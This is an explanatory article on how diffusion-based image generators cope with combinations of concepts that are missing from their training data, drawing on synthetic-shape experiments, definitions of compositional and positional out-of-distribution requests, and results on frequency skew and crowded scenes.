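# How image generators handle combinations of concepts never seen together in training

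## How image generators learn concepts from captioned images

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that turn a written description into a picture. Many are diffusion models, which learn by removing noise from captioned images. Generators can produce scenes that nobody has photographed, yet they sometimes fail at requests that look much easier. Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, trained small diffusion models on pictures of two overlapping coloured shapes in which the back shape was blue if and only if it was a circle. The training data included many blue circles at the back and many red and green squares there, but the models failed when prompted for a blue shape other than a circle at the back, such as a blue square. Steering, which adds a learned vector to the network's internal activations, had moderate success with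 the same requests.

### Training on noise

The network is trained to predict the noise that has been added to an image, not to draw an image from scratch. This training task helps explain why a blue square could be difficult to generate.

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a clean training image $x_0$, which is just a long list of pixel values, and mix it with random noise:

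$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a list of the same length filled with random draws from a normal distribution, $t$ is a step number between 1 and 1,000, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $t$ grows. With the schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, the image's weight in the mixture is 0.99995 at step 1, about 0.28 at step 500 and about 0.006 at step 1,000, which leaves almost pure noise.

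The network receives the noisy image $x_t$, the step number $t$ and, in a text-to-image model, the caption $y$. Training minimises the squared error of its guess:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,y,\,t,\,\varepsilon}\,\big\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)\big\|^2$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)$ for its estimate of the noise. The squared double bars stand for the sum of the squared differences between each number in the true noise and the corresponding number in the estimate. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over captioned training images, steps and draws of noise. In practice, the training program picks a few captioned images, picks a random step and random noise for each, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly. It repeats this many thousands of times.

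The network cannot recover the exact noise, because many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, the guess with the lowest squared error is the average of the noise over all those possibilities. That average covers only training images and their captions. If no training image shows a blue square at the back, the loss never compares the network's guess for that caption with a correct answer. Two networks could therefore reach the same loss but respond quite differently to that caption.

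To generate an image, the sampling program runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise at step 1,000. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image. The program then subtracts a small preset fraction of that estimate, rescales the result and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise. Coarse structure forms before fine detail. Because the starting noise is random, the same caption produces a different picture each time, and a model can succeed on some attempts and fail on others.

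Theorists often describe the same network through a quantity called the score. At each noise level some noisy images are more probable than others; write $p_t$ for that distribution. The score is $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, the direction in which a small change to the noisy image $x$ makes it more probable most quickly. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe it as a nudge toward more likely regions. A network that guesses noise already supplies it, since the estimated score is simply the guessed noise with its sign flipped, divided by the noise's weight in the mixture:

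$$s_\theta(x_t, t) = -\,\frac{\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The appendix to *Delta Rectified Flow Sampling for Text-to-Image Editing* (2025) gives the relation between the noise and the score, which point in opposite directions. The noise leads away from plausible images, so the score leads back toward them. With a caption, the score leads toward images that are plausible for that caption. For an unseen combination, the network has to produce a score that it never fit during training.

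### How the caption reaches the image network

A separate network called a text encoder first converts each token in the caption (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the neighbouring words. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used T5-Small, an encoder that other researchers had trained on text, and kept its weights frozen. It turns one of their captions, such as "a blue circle behind a red square", into ten vectors of 512 numbers each.

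The vectors then enter the image network through cross-attention. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind the open generator Stable Diffusion, added cross-attention to diffusion models as a general way of conditioning them. As the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes, the network computes a query for each location in the image, and a key and a value for each token of the caption. It compares each location's query with all the keys and gives that location a blend of the values, with more weight on the tokens whose keys match. If training went well, the region becoming the back shape can therefore draw mainly on "blue" and "circle", while the neighbouring shape draws on "red".

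Large generators use some techniques that the smallest experimental models do without. They commonly denoise a compressed version of the image, then decode it into pixels. They can also use classifier-free guidance, which combines a noise prediction made with the caption and one made without it to give the caption more weight (*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, 2026).

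Some experiments use labels instead of text. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave their models strings of binary digits, with 000 standing for a large red circle and 100 for a large red triangle. They avoided text because a text encoder may fail to keep the relevant concepts apart, which makes it hard to tell whether the image network caused a bad picture. Labels also make the task easier than interpreting an English prompt, where the network has to match each colour word to the right shape.

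This research uses two image network designs. One, the U-Net, is built from convolutions, which are small filters that slide across the image. It shrinks the image in stages to a narrow middle layer, then enlarges it again. Shortcuts carry detail from each shrinking stage directly to the enlarging stage of the same size.

A diffusion transformer splits the image, or a compressed version of it, into small patches and treats each patch as a token, much as a language model treats words. All the patches exchange information through attention, and labels can be added to the sequence as extra tokens.

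Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, and so did mainstream generators until about 2023, according to *oboro* (2025), a paper on training image models with limited data. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) showed that a transformer could replace the U-Net, and most of the larger generators now use one. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained both designs on the same data at about 22 million weights each. On arrows at angles outside the training range, the transformer was right 68.0% of the time and the U-Net 11.2%. On numbers of objects outside the training range, the U-Net did better, at 79.6% to the transformer's 52.5%. These tests used unseen values of a single property, so they don't settle how either design handles unseen pairings, but they are a good reason to check whether a finding about one design holds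 for the other.

### Factors, concepts and combinations

A factor is a property that varies between images, such as the colour of the back shape. A concept is one value of a factor, such as blue. A combination is a set of concepts, one for each factor of interest. Everything else about the image, such as the exact position of the shapes, can vary within a combination. Okawa and colleagues call a factor a "concept variable" and a concept a "concept value", while Sethi and colleagues use the term "skills".

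For the back shape alone, the data in the opening example look like this:

| Back shape | circle | triangle | square |
|---|---|---|---|
| **blue** | in training | absent | absent |
| **red** | absent | in training | in training |
| **green** | absent | in training | in training |

Four of the nine cells are empty, but every row and every column has at least one filled cell, so the network sees each colour and each shape at the back. A combination that never appears in the training images is out-of-distribution (OOD). If the researchers left it out deliberately to ask for it later, it is also a held-out combination. Coverage is the share of all possible combinations that appear in training, here five ninths. An OOD combination may pair concepts that have each appeared in their own slot, as the blue square does, or it may put a concept in a slot it never occupied.

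Grids grow quickly because the number of combinations is the product of the number of values for each factor. The full dataset of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues has four factors (back colour, back shape, front colour, front shape) with three values each. That would make 81 combinations, but the two shapes always differ in colour, which leaves 54. Each combination has 1,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, for a total of 54,000. Okawa and colleagues used two shapes, two colours and two sizes, which make eight combinations, and Sethi and colleagues used four shapes and eight colours, which make 32. No collection of photographs could include every combination that ordinary language can describe, so a useful generator must be able to produce some that are missing from its training data.

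### Why researchers train small models on synthetic images

An outsider who asks a commercial generator for something odd cannot tell whether the request was new to the model. Sethi and colleagues object to the usual prompt-following benchmarks for this reason, because the models' training data are hidden and a good score could reflect either familiar patterns or an ability to generalise.

Failures are equally hard to interpret. Okawa and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion v2.1 for animals in unusual colours. Lizards and goldfish came out well, but with a panda the model tended to change the background or the lighting instead of the animal. They attribute this to the training data, which probably contained no pandas in other colours. That is plausible, but it is a guess, and we would need to know what the training data contained to interpret the failure.

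Studying missing combinations is difficult even when the training data are public. Stable Diffusion's training images come mainly from LAION, an open collection of image-text pairs, so Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues could estimate how common a concept was by counting words and word pairs in LAION's English captions. But captions leave out much of what their pictures show, so a low count for a phrase does not prove that the pairing is missing from the images. Photographs also vary in many ways at once, which makes it hard to attribute a failure to any one gap in the data.

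With synthetic images, experimenters write the program that draws the data, so they know exactly which combinations of concepts are missing. The models can also be small enough that training a new one for each variation of the dataset takes little compute. The U-Net of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues has 3.7 million weights, whereas the one in Stable Diffusion has about 860 million. Okawa and colleagues compare the approach to using mice and fruit flies in neuroscience, and caution that their observations are a source of hypotheses about large generators and should not be applied to them directly. Sethi and colleagues also leave open how far their results carry over to natural images. A flat triangle on a plain background has no texture, no shadow and no history of appearing beside other objects, and any of these differences might affect whether a generator can draw a blue panda.

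### Scoring the pictures

Every accuracy figure in this research depends on how researchers decide what a generated image shows. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues define a combination's reachability as the share of images that contain it when the model is asked for it in a particular way, such as with a prompt. They generate 100 images per test and run each one through three small classifiers, networks trained to name the back shape, the front shape and the pair of colours. An image counts as correct only if all the labels match the request. Images with more or fewer than two colours besides black count as wrong, and people reviewed the ambiguous cases.

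These classifiers were right on 96.63% of 5,400 human-labelled images, making about 180 mistakes. However, those images came from models trained on balanced data. A model trained on biased data may well produce in-between shapes, such as a square with rounded corners, and the check does not establish how well the classifiers handle those. Scores also vary by chance. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its score on 100 images will typically be about five points above or below that. Classifier mistakes and chance could therefore explain a gap of a few points between two methods, but not a gap of forty.

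Okawa and colleagues also used a trained classifier for each of the three factors, but multiplied the probabilities that the classifiers assigned to the requested values. Three classifiers that are each 90% confident give a score of 0.73, and three that guess at random between two options give 0.125. This score isn't the share of correct pictures, so the two shouldn't be compared. The classifiers were also trained on the diffusion model's own training images, which didn't include the withheld combinations.

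Sethi and colleagues drew their training data by explicit rules, so they could also measure the output by rules instead of using trained judges. Their program separates the object from the background, assigns its average colour to the nearest of eight palette colours, and matches its outline against templates. All correctly drawn test images pass these checks, but the checks can understate accuracy when the output is messy. When the models had to combine a shape with a number of objects, shape accuracy on held-out combinations was only 10.0% even at 75% coverage. Most of the pictures showed objects that touched, which the program treats as a single blob that matches no template. The drawings were faulty, but the 10.0% figure does not mean that the models drew the wrong shape nine times out of ten.

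The largest uncertainty often comes from differences between trained models. A random seed fixes a model's starting weights and the other chance events of training, and two models that differ only in their seed can behave very differently on inputs they never saw. For the arrows at unseen angles, the 68.0% that Sethi and colleagues report is an average over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Hardly any single model resembles that average: four of the ten handled every unseen angle with an average error below 2 degrees, three were off by 8 to 15 degrees, and three failed, with errors above 30 degrees. The spread is smaller for new pairings of colour and shape. At a nominal coverage of 25%, held-out combinations had the right shape 93.2% of the time over six seeds, with a standard deviation of 14.9 points. Since no model can score above 100%, a spread this wide requires at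 least one of the six to have scored below 70%. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues average four models per condition, which is enough to detect a large effect but too few to estimate how often a newly trained model would depart from it.

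## Two ways a combination can be new: compositional and positional

In the opening example, no training image had a blue square at the back, but many had something blue there and many had a square there. Suppose instead that red shapes appeared only at the front in training. A red triangle behind a green square would then put red in a position where no training image had it. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call the blue square compositionally out-of-distribution and the red triangle positionally out-of-distribution. They use the distinction to help explain why some unseen combinations are easier to generate than others.

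### The dataset and the definitions

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues write each of their 54 combinations as a list of four concepts in the order back colour, back shape, front colour, front shape. For example, (blue, circle, red, triangle) means a blue circle behind a red triangle. Each place in the list is called a slot. The two shapes never share a colour, so there are 9 possible pairings of colour and shape for the back and, for each of those, 6 for the front.

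The drawing program picks a centre for the back shape and then a random centre nearby for the front shape, so that a good part of the back shape stays visible. In the balanced dataset, at least about 49% of a back triangle is visible, 52% of a back circle and 59% of a back square. Exact location varies from image to image, but it isn't one of the four factors and isn't in the captions.

In the definitions, $(f_1, \dots, f_m)$ is a combination with one concept in each of $m$ slots, and $[f_1, \dots, f_m]_{\mathcal{X}}$ is the set of training images that show all of those concepts in those slots.

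- A generated image with the concepts $(f_1, \dots, f_m)$ is OOD if $[f_1, \dots, f_m]_{\mathcal{X}} = \emptyset$, meaning that no training image shows that combination.
- An OOD combination is compositionally OOD if, for every slot $j$, some combination in the training set has $f_j$ in slot $j$.
- An OOD combination is positionally OOD if it is not compositionally OOD and there is a permutation $\rho$ of the slot numbers for which the training set contains $(f_{\rho(1)}, \dots, f_{\rho(m)})$.

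The permutation can reorder the slots in any way, but one that puts a colour in a shape slot will never match a training image. The three useful permutations in this dataset are swapping the two colours, swapping the two shapes, and doing both.

The compositional definition is close to standard usage. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), a paper on image-recognition models, informally describes compositional generalisation as handling unknown combinations of known concepts. *Compositional Conservatism* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses "out-of-combination" for problems where inputs have two components and training covers each component but not necessarily their pairing. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues define "known" separately for each position, so red is a known back colour only if it appeared at the back in training.

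The two categories cannot overlap, but only because the positional definition excludes anything that is already compositional. If every blue shape at the back of a training image is a circle, and every circle at the back is blue, then a blue square behind a red circle is compositionally OOD. Swapping its two shapes gives a blue circle behind a red square, which the training set contains, so without the exclusion the request would also be positionally OOD.

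Both definitions depend on whether a concept ever occurred in a slot during training, not on how often. If red never occurs at the back, a red triangle behind a green square is positionally OOD. If the training set also included one picture of a red square behind a blue circle, the same request would be compositionally OOD. Yet one picture among 54,000 would hardly change the trained model.

### Counting the missing combinations

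Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues create each kind of gap by removing combinations from the full grid. They add images to the remaining combinations to keep the total near 54,000, so a failure cannot be due to a smaller dataset. Each combination has about 1,500 images when 36 remain and about 1,800 when 30 remain.

| Rule for the training data | Combinations left | Combinations missing | Status of the missing ones |
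|---|---|---|---|
| Back shape is blue if and only if it is a circle | 30 | 24 | all compositionally OOD |
| No red at the back | 36 | 18 | all positionally OOD |
| No square in front | 36 | 18 | 12 positionally OOD, 6 neither |

If the back shape is blue exactly when it is a circle, there are five kinds of back shape. Each can stand behind six kinds of front shape, which makes 30 combinations. Of the 24 missing combinations, 12 have a blue triangle or square at the back and 12 have a red or green circle there. All 24 are compositionally OOD because every colour and every shape still occurs in every slot.

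The label "compositionally OOD" also covers a much smaller gap. In a separate test, the researchers removed only the combination they planned to prompt for and kept the other 53. The training set then included all six combinations that differ from the missing one by a single concept. Under the tie, when the missing combination is a blue square behind a red circle, the training set has only two of those six: the scene with a green square at the back and the scene with a blue circle there. Prompting worked after the single removal but failed under the tie, so we can't judge how hard a request will be from that label.

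Removing red as a back colour from the training set deletes 18 combinations (three back shapes, two front colours, three front shapes). None of them is compositionally OOD, because red never occurs as a back colour in training. All 18 are positionally OOD, because swapping the colours puts red in front, where it does occur in training.

Because the two shapes in an image can't share a colour, removing red from the back has a side effect. In the remaining training images, every green front shape has blue behind it, and every blue front shape has green behind it. The researchers' test request, a red triangle behind a green square, therefore puts red in a new position and also breaks the pattern for green front shapes. If a model fails, the new position may not be the only reason. Removing a shape doesn't have this side effect, because the two can be the same shape.

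Removing the square from the front also deletes 18 combinations (six colour pairs, each with three back shapes). In 12 of them, the back shape is a circle or a triangle. These are positionally OOD, because swapping the shapes moves the square to the back, where the training set has it. The other six have a square in both places and are OOD, but they fit neither definition. They are not compositionally OOD, because no training image has a square in front. They are not positionally OOD either, because swapping the shapes or the colours still leaves a square in front.

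Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues do not discuss this gap, which appears only when the cases are counted. It does not affect their result for the missing front square, because the combination they asked for, again a red triangle behind a green square, is among the 12. But the other 6 of the 18 unseen combinations fit neither of their two categories. One way to close the gap is to drop the requirement about rearranging the whole combination and require only that each concept missing from its own slot occurs in another slot of the same kind. All 18 would then be positionally OOD. That seems closer to the idea behind the definition, because a square in front is equally new whatever is behind it.

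By a strict reading of the definitions, some combinations outside the grid of 54 are also compositionally OOD. Every colour occurs in both colour slots of the full dataset, so a red circle behind a red square qualifies, as do the other 26 combinations with a repeated colour. The researchers never ask for these, and their scoring would mark such a picture as wrong because it does not show exactly two colours.

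### The distinction depends on the choice of factors

Nothing in the images requires this list of four slots. One could instead describe each shape separately, by its colour, its shape and its place, with "back" and "front" as the two values of place. Colour and place then form a grid of six cells, and removing red from the back empties one of them:

| Place | red | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
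| **back** | absent | in training | in training |
| **front** | in training | in training | in training |

The training images contain the color red and shapes at the back, but no red shapes at the back. This combination is therefore new in the same way as the blue square.

In *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat a scene as a set of bindings between concepts, which they call fillers, and abstract positions, which they call roles. If a concept never occurs in a position, one binding is missing from the grid of concepts and positions. They note two natural ways to choose the roles: from the grammar of the caption, as subject and object, or from the image, as top and bottom.

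The distinction between grammar and image also matters for the overlapping shapes, because every caption names the back shape first, as in "a blue circle behind a red square". Removing red from the back of the pictures therefore also removes it from the first half of the captions. If a model then fails to put red at the back, the cause could be how it uses the text, how it draws the image, or both.

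Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning to Extrapolate* that, under certain conditions, a change of variables can make a learning problem easier by turning extrapolation beyond the training data into recombination of parts the data already cover. They studied prediction and imitation learning, but the same point about variables applies to image generation.

How a model receives requests can affect which description of a new combination fits better. In a caption, "red" is the same word whichever shape it describes, so what the network learns about red in front could carry over to the back. If a model instead took four separate labels, one for each slot, it might learn a separate vector for every value of each label. Training images without red at the back would then never adjust the vector for "back colour: red". Asking for it would give the image network an essentially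 arbitrary input, so for that model red at the back would be closer to an unseen value than to a new pairing.

The two positions also differ visually. Red looks the same in both, but the front shape always covers part of the back one. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues note that if squares occur only at the back, no training image shows a complete square, so the model has to assemble one from partial views. This difficulty remains even if we call "back" and "front" values of a factor, because the choice of factors affects only what we call the gap, not how much the model can carry over from its training images.

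Positional gaps require at least two slots that can hold the same concepts. The researchers repeated some of their tests on 16,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, using two factors, gender and whether the person wears a hat. A hat cannot move into the gender slot, so they say that the positional relations don't apply to these images. The relations also don't apply to the single objects that Okawa and colleagues used, so their held-out combinations were all compositional.

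### Unseen values and unseen locations

A request can also contain a value that never appeared in any slot during training. Sethi and colleagues trained models on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels and then asked for radii of up to 30 pixels. A radius of 25 pixels is neither compositionally nor positionally OOD, because rearranging training concepts cannot produce it.

An experiment on new pairings has to rule out this case. *CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) does so with a condition called support cover, which requires every value of every factor in the grid to appear somewhere in training. In its example of handwritten digits in ten colours, a digit in an eleventh colour lies outside the problem studied. When a training set meets this condition, every combination in the grid that is missing from training is compositionally OOD. Removing red from the back breaks the condition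 if back colour is its own factor, but not if colour and place are separate factors.

Sethi and colleagues likewise made sure that every value appeared in at least one training combination, and they scored unseen pairings separately from values outside the training range. Models that took both a size and a location, and were trained on 75% of the combinations, produced the right size 99.7% of the time for unseen pairings of familiar values, but only 21.8% of the time when the requested size was outside the training range.

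In these experiments, "position" means an object's coordinates on the canvas, and a location outside the trained region is another unseen value. When asked for such locations, the same models placed the object correctly only 3.7% of the time, and size accuracy fell to 8.9% even though the models had seen those sizes in training. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), which studies models that analyse images, also treats location this way in one test, leaving the last seven of 32 horizontal coordinates out of training.

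Location can also be part of a compositional gap. *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024) describes a training set that leaves out squares in one half of the canvas. Other shapes occur in that half and squares occur in the other, so a square in the first half is a new pairing of a familiar shape with a familiar location. This differs from "positionally OOD", where the position is a slot such as back or front. A red shape could be new to the back slot even if red shapes in the front slot had appeared at every spot on the canvas.

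### Three things called bias

The word "bias" is just as ambiguous. It may mean that some concepts or combinations appear more often than others, that some combinations do not appear at all, or that two concepts appear only together.

The boundaries between these senses vary from paper to paper. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) uses "low-data drift" for unequal frequencies, and treats an unseen value as a special case with a frequency of zero. Missing combinations can affect a model very differently from rare ones, even though the same reasoning would class them as extremely rare. Gaudi and colleagues found this with coloured digits. They trained one diffusion model on equally common combinations of digit and colour, one on all the combinations at unequal frequencies, and one on only some of them. Asked for a digit and a colour together, the first two models each got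 both right in 99.98% of images. The third got both right in 33.14%, averaged over all combinations, including those it had trained on.

Unequal frequencies did lower accuracy when the researchers added the model's score for the digit alone to its score for the colour alone (after subtracting the score for no label). This method should work if the model treats digit and colour as independent. Accuracy was 98.15% with equal frequencies, 86.10% with unequal ones and 7.40% with missing combinations. A model can thus draw every combination correctly on request and still have learned that certain digits tend to go with certain colours.

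In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) vary frequencies and missing combinations in separate experiments. One task pairs a sphere with a cube, each in one of ten colours, which makes a grid of 100 colour pairs. To study frequencies, they make some sphere colours more common than others. To study missing combinations, they remove up to eight diagonals from the grid and keep the remaining pairs equally common. A diagonal takes at most one cell from any row or column, so every sphere colour and every cube colour in the held-out pairs still appears in at least two training pairs.

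Tied concepts, which many papers call a spurious correlation, are one pattern of missing combinations. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), a study of image classifiers, gives the example of a dataset that contains only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. Every colour is tied to a shape, leaving three of the nine possible pairings. The blue circle of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues is a milder case, since red and green still combine freely with triangles and squares. When each factor has only two values, tying one pair also ties the other. When the researchers tied "man" to "wearing a hat" in the face photographs, they also tied "woman" to "without a hat", leaving two of the four combinations.

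Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues reserve "biases" for concepts that consistently occur together and use "scarcity" for concepts that appear in few images. But tying two concepts together also changes how often each one appears. When the 30 remaining combinations have equal numbers of images, blue falls from a third of the back shapes to a fifth, while red and green rise to two fifths each. The researchers then weaken the tie by gradually adding images with blue triangles and squares at the back, which makes those combinations rare instead of missing. From the first such image, a blue shape at the back is no longer always a circle, but a circle there is still always blue because red and green circles remain absent.

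## How many combinations a model must see before it can supply the rest

When Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues included all 54 combinations in the training data, more than 90% of the pictures generated from prompts showed the requested combination.

Removing just one of the 54 combinations from training would make a request for it only slightly new, because the model would still see all its parts. If the missing combination is a red triangle behind a green square, each of its four concepts still occurs in its own slot in 17 of the other 53 combinations. Any two of them, such as red and triangle at the back, occur together in at least five, and any three in at least one. The tie between blue and circle leaves out much more, because even the pair "blue" and "square" never occurs at the back.

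### Learning the concepts before the combination

Okawa and colleagues gave an early account of how models develop the ability to fill such gaps. They trained a U-Net on four of the eight combinations of shape, colour and size: a large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in one concept. They call the number of concepts in which two combinations differ the concept distance. Three of the held-out combinations are at a distance of one from their nearest training combination, and the fourth, a small blue triangle, is at a distance of two.

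The model learned in that order. By the fourth epoch (pass through the training data) it drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but until about the tenth it coloured nearly everything red, the most common colour in training. Around epoch 20 it could draw blue for the held-out combinations at distance one. It could draw the small blue triangle only around epoch 40, when the score for that combination rose abruptly, long after the model had learned its training combinations.

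They explain the sudden rise by multiplication. If a model gets shape, colour and size right independently of one another, its chance of getting all three right is

$$P(\text{all right}) = P(\text{shape}) \times P(\text{colour}) \times P(\text{size})$$

A model that gets shape and size each right 95% of the time, but colour only 10% of the time, draws the full combination in 9% of its attempts. If its colour accuracy improves to 50%, that figure rises to 45%, and at 95% it reaches 86%. Almost the entire rise happens while the model learns colour, even though it learned shape and size much earlier.

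Some of this suddenness comes from the scoring. Okawa and colleagues multiply the classifiers' probabilities, so one low value pulls the whole score down, whereas an average of the same three values climbs much more smoothly. The model does start producing blue late, though, as the pictures show. Multiplication also gives the true success rate only if mistakes on different concepts are independent, which they aren't if, for example, the model draws a circle whenever it draws something blue.

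Okawa and colleagues add a toy model of the timing. Suppose each ability has a probability $p$ of being learned at any training step, and the model never forgets it. The probability that it has learned all $n$ abilities by step $t$ is

$$P(n) = \big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, the formula gives these values:

| Training steps | One ability | All of three abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 6% |
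| 20 | 64% | 26% |
| 40 | 87% | 66% |
| 60 | 95% | 87% |

A model has a 90% chance of having learned one ability after 45 steps, three after 66 and ten after 89. More complex combinations therefore come later, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts. The formula assumes that an ability works everywhere once the model has it, so a model that can turn a circle blue can also turn a triangle blue. The main question about unseen combinations is whether this assumption is true.

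This was not true for another of their training sets, which also contained four of the eight combinations, with the binary labels 000, 100, 001 and 111. Every digit takes both values, so all the missing combinations are compositionally OOD. But the second digit is 1 only in 111, which differs from each of the other three labels in at least two digits, so the model never saw that digit change on its own. When asked for 010 and 011, which both call for a circle, the model drew small triangles. In the first training set, each digit changed alone between 000 and one of the other labels.

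Further training did not fix the failure. After the researchers added the combination 101, the model still drew small triangles for 010 and 011. When they added 010 or 011 instead, the new pictures overwrote what the model had learned.

They also varied the number of pictures of a single training combination between 0 and 300. About ten pictures of a large blue circle were enough for the model to start changing colours correctly, but it began changing shapes only after the number of large red triangles passed a threshold. Held-out combinations needed more pictures than training combinations did. On photographs of celebrity faces, sorted by gender, smile and hair colour, the order by concept distance held only partly. Accuracy on one held-out combination rose before accuracy on the training combinations. They attribute this to the unequal numbers of women and men in the collection.

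In *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied the same order mathematically in a simpler task. Their network learns to copy points from several clusters, laid out like the cells of a grid, and is tested on a cluster left out of training. In their analysis, the error on that cluster can fall and then rise for a while early in training. A researcher who tests a model only once during training could therefore mistake a temporary setback for a lasting inability.

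### Removing diagonals from a ten-by-ten grid

Two values per factor make a very small grid. Jeong and colleagues also point out that experiments like the one by Okawa and colleagues show a single object whose colour and size vary continuously, which gives the model much denser coverage than real data would. Their own framework, MOSAIC, generates scenes with several simple 3D objects and uses ten separate values for each factor. It has three tasks:

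- **Attributes:** the colour of a sphere and the colour of a cube.
- **Counting:** the number of spheres, from one to ten, and the colour they share.
- **Spatial relations:** the direction from a brown sphere to a second sphere, in ten ranges of 18 degrees, and the colour of the second sphere.

Each task makes a grid of 100 pairs. The researchers removed 0, 1, 3, 5 or 8 diagonals, so each value kept 10, 9, 7, 5 or 2 partners. They added images of the remaining pairs to keep the total near 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000. They trained U-Nets and diffusion transformers of about 90 million weights, which received the requests as labels. They then used classifiers to judge 50 generated images per pair.

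On pairs from the training data, the transformers did well at attributes and spatial relations whatever the size of the dataset. Counting was less reliable and improved with more images. On unseen pairs, accuracy fell in every task as more diagonals were missing from the training data. It fell least for attributes, more for counting, and most steeply for spatial relations. More images raised accuracy but did not stop the decline. The U-Nets did much worse once more than half of the pairs were missing. The accuracies appear only in charts, so the order of the tasks is more certain than values read off the curves.

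The mistakes also differed between colour, number and direction. With five diagonals missing, wrong colours were usually close to the right one, such as red or blue in place of purple, and wrong counts were usually off by one. Wrong directions were scattered over the whole circle. The models seem to have generalised approximately to the unseen pairs for colour and number, but much less for direction.

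Jeong and colleagues tried several remedies. Longer training did not help, since accuracy on unseen pairs levelled off. The small network that turns labels into vectors might have been blending the two requested values, so the researchers trained it separately to keep them apart and then froze it. This improved accuracy only marginally in the U-Net. The transformer improved more noticeably, both with a frozen label network and with the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Accuracy still fell as the gaps grew. Restricting the objects to fixed regions of the scene made counts and directions somewhat more accurate on unseen pairs but colours less accurate, so the overall result hardly changed.

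### Pairs of objects

Another version of MOSAIC replaces the simple objects with ten categories, including bicycles, laptops, dogs and beds. Each scene contains two objects, the camera distance varies, and one object often hides part of the other. Jeong and colleagues again removed diagonals, and they describe the missing cells as pairs that never appear together in training. Accuracy stayed high on training pairs but fell quickly on unseen ones as the researchers removed more pairs. The models often drew only one object or the wrong second object.

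This is a more realistic failure than a wrongly coloured sphere, but not all the removed pairs are new to the model, because the grid lists each pair of different categories twice, once in each order. A bicycle with a couch is on the second diagonal, and a couch with a bicycle is on the tenth. With up to five diagonals removed, every missing pair of different objects is still in the training data in the opposite order. Only pairs of identical objects, such as two laptops, are completely absent. With eight diagonals removed, 25 of the 45 pairs of different categories are missing in both orders.

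If the order of the labels doesn't change the scene, many of the "unseen" requests describe scenes that were in the training data with the labels reversed. Failures on those requests would be failures to interpret the labels, and would be weaker evidence about the model's ability to draw two objects that never appeared together in training. Scoring pairs missing in one order separately from pairs missing in both would show how much of the decline comes from each cause.

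### Unequal frequencies and crowded scenes

Generators may struggle with several objects because some pairs of concepts are missing from their training data or because some concepts are rare. In LAION's captions, high numbers of objects are less common than low ones, and Stable Diffusion 3 gets the high numbers wrong more often. That correlation is hard to interpret, because a picture of nine dogs is both rarer and harder to draw than a picture of one.

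Jeong and colleagues separated the two explanations with experiments in which no value was missing. They trained one set of models on equal numbers of images for each of ten classes, and another on a skewed set modelled on LAION, in which the most common class had 22.55% of the images and the rarest had 3%. Even with the skewed data, both types of network exceeded 90% accuracy on attributes and spatial relations at every dataset size from 2,000 to 100,000 images.

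The results for counting were very different and depended mostly on the number of training images. With 2,000 images, the models were nearly perfect because they reproduced training pictures almost exactly. With 10,000 or 50,000, they did badly because there were too many pictures to memorise and apparently too few to learn the general rule. With 100,000, accuracy recovered. Skewed data lowered accuracy somewhat at the middle sizes but did not change the pattern.

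Crowding had a larger effect. With 10,000 images, accuracy on attributes and spatial relations also fell when scenes contained up to ten objects instead of two, though it stayed higher than for counting. Counting improved greatly when each sphere had to stay within its own region of the scene. When the researchers repeated this test with cars on textured backgrounds, accuracy with 10,000 images rose from 70.0% with random placement to 99.2% with fixed regions. The clearest comparison used 10,000 images with equal numbers of each count, so rarity cannot explain the difference in accuracy between counts. At its best checkpoint, the U-Net got single-sphere scenes right every time and ten-sphere scenes only 44% of the time.

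This finding may not hold for more heavily skewed data. The most common class had 7.5 times as many images as the rarest, whereas "in front of" is more than ten times as common in LAION captions as "left of" or "right of". Many concepts appear in far fewer than 3% of images on the web. The experiments show that crowding matters more than moderate imbalance, but they did not test concepts that are almost absent from the training data.

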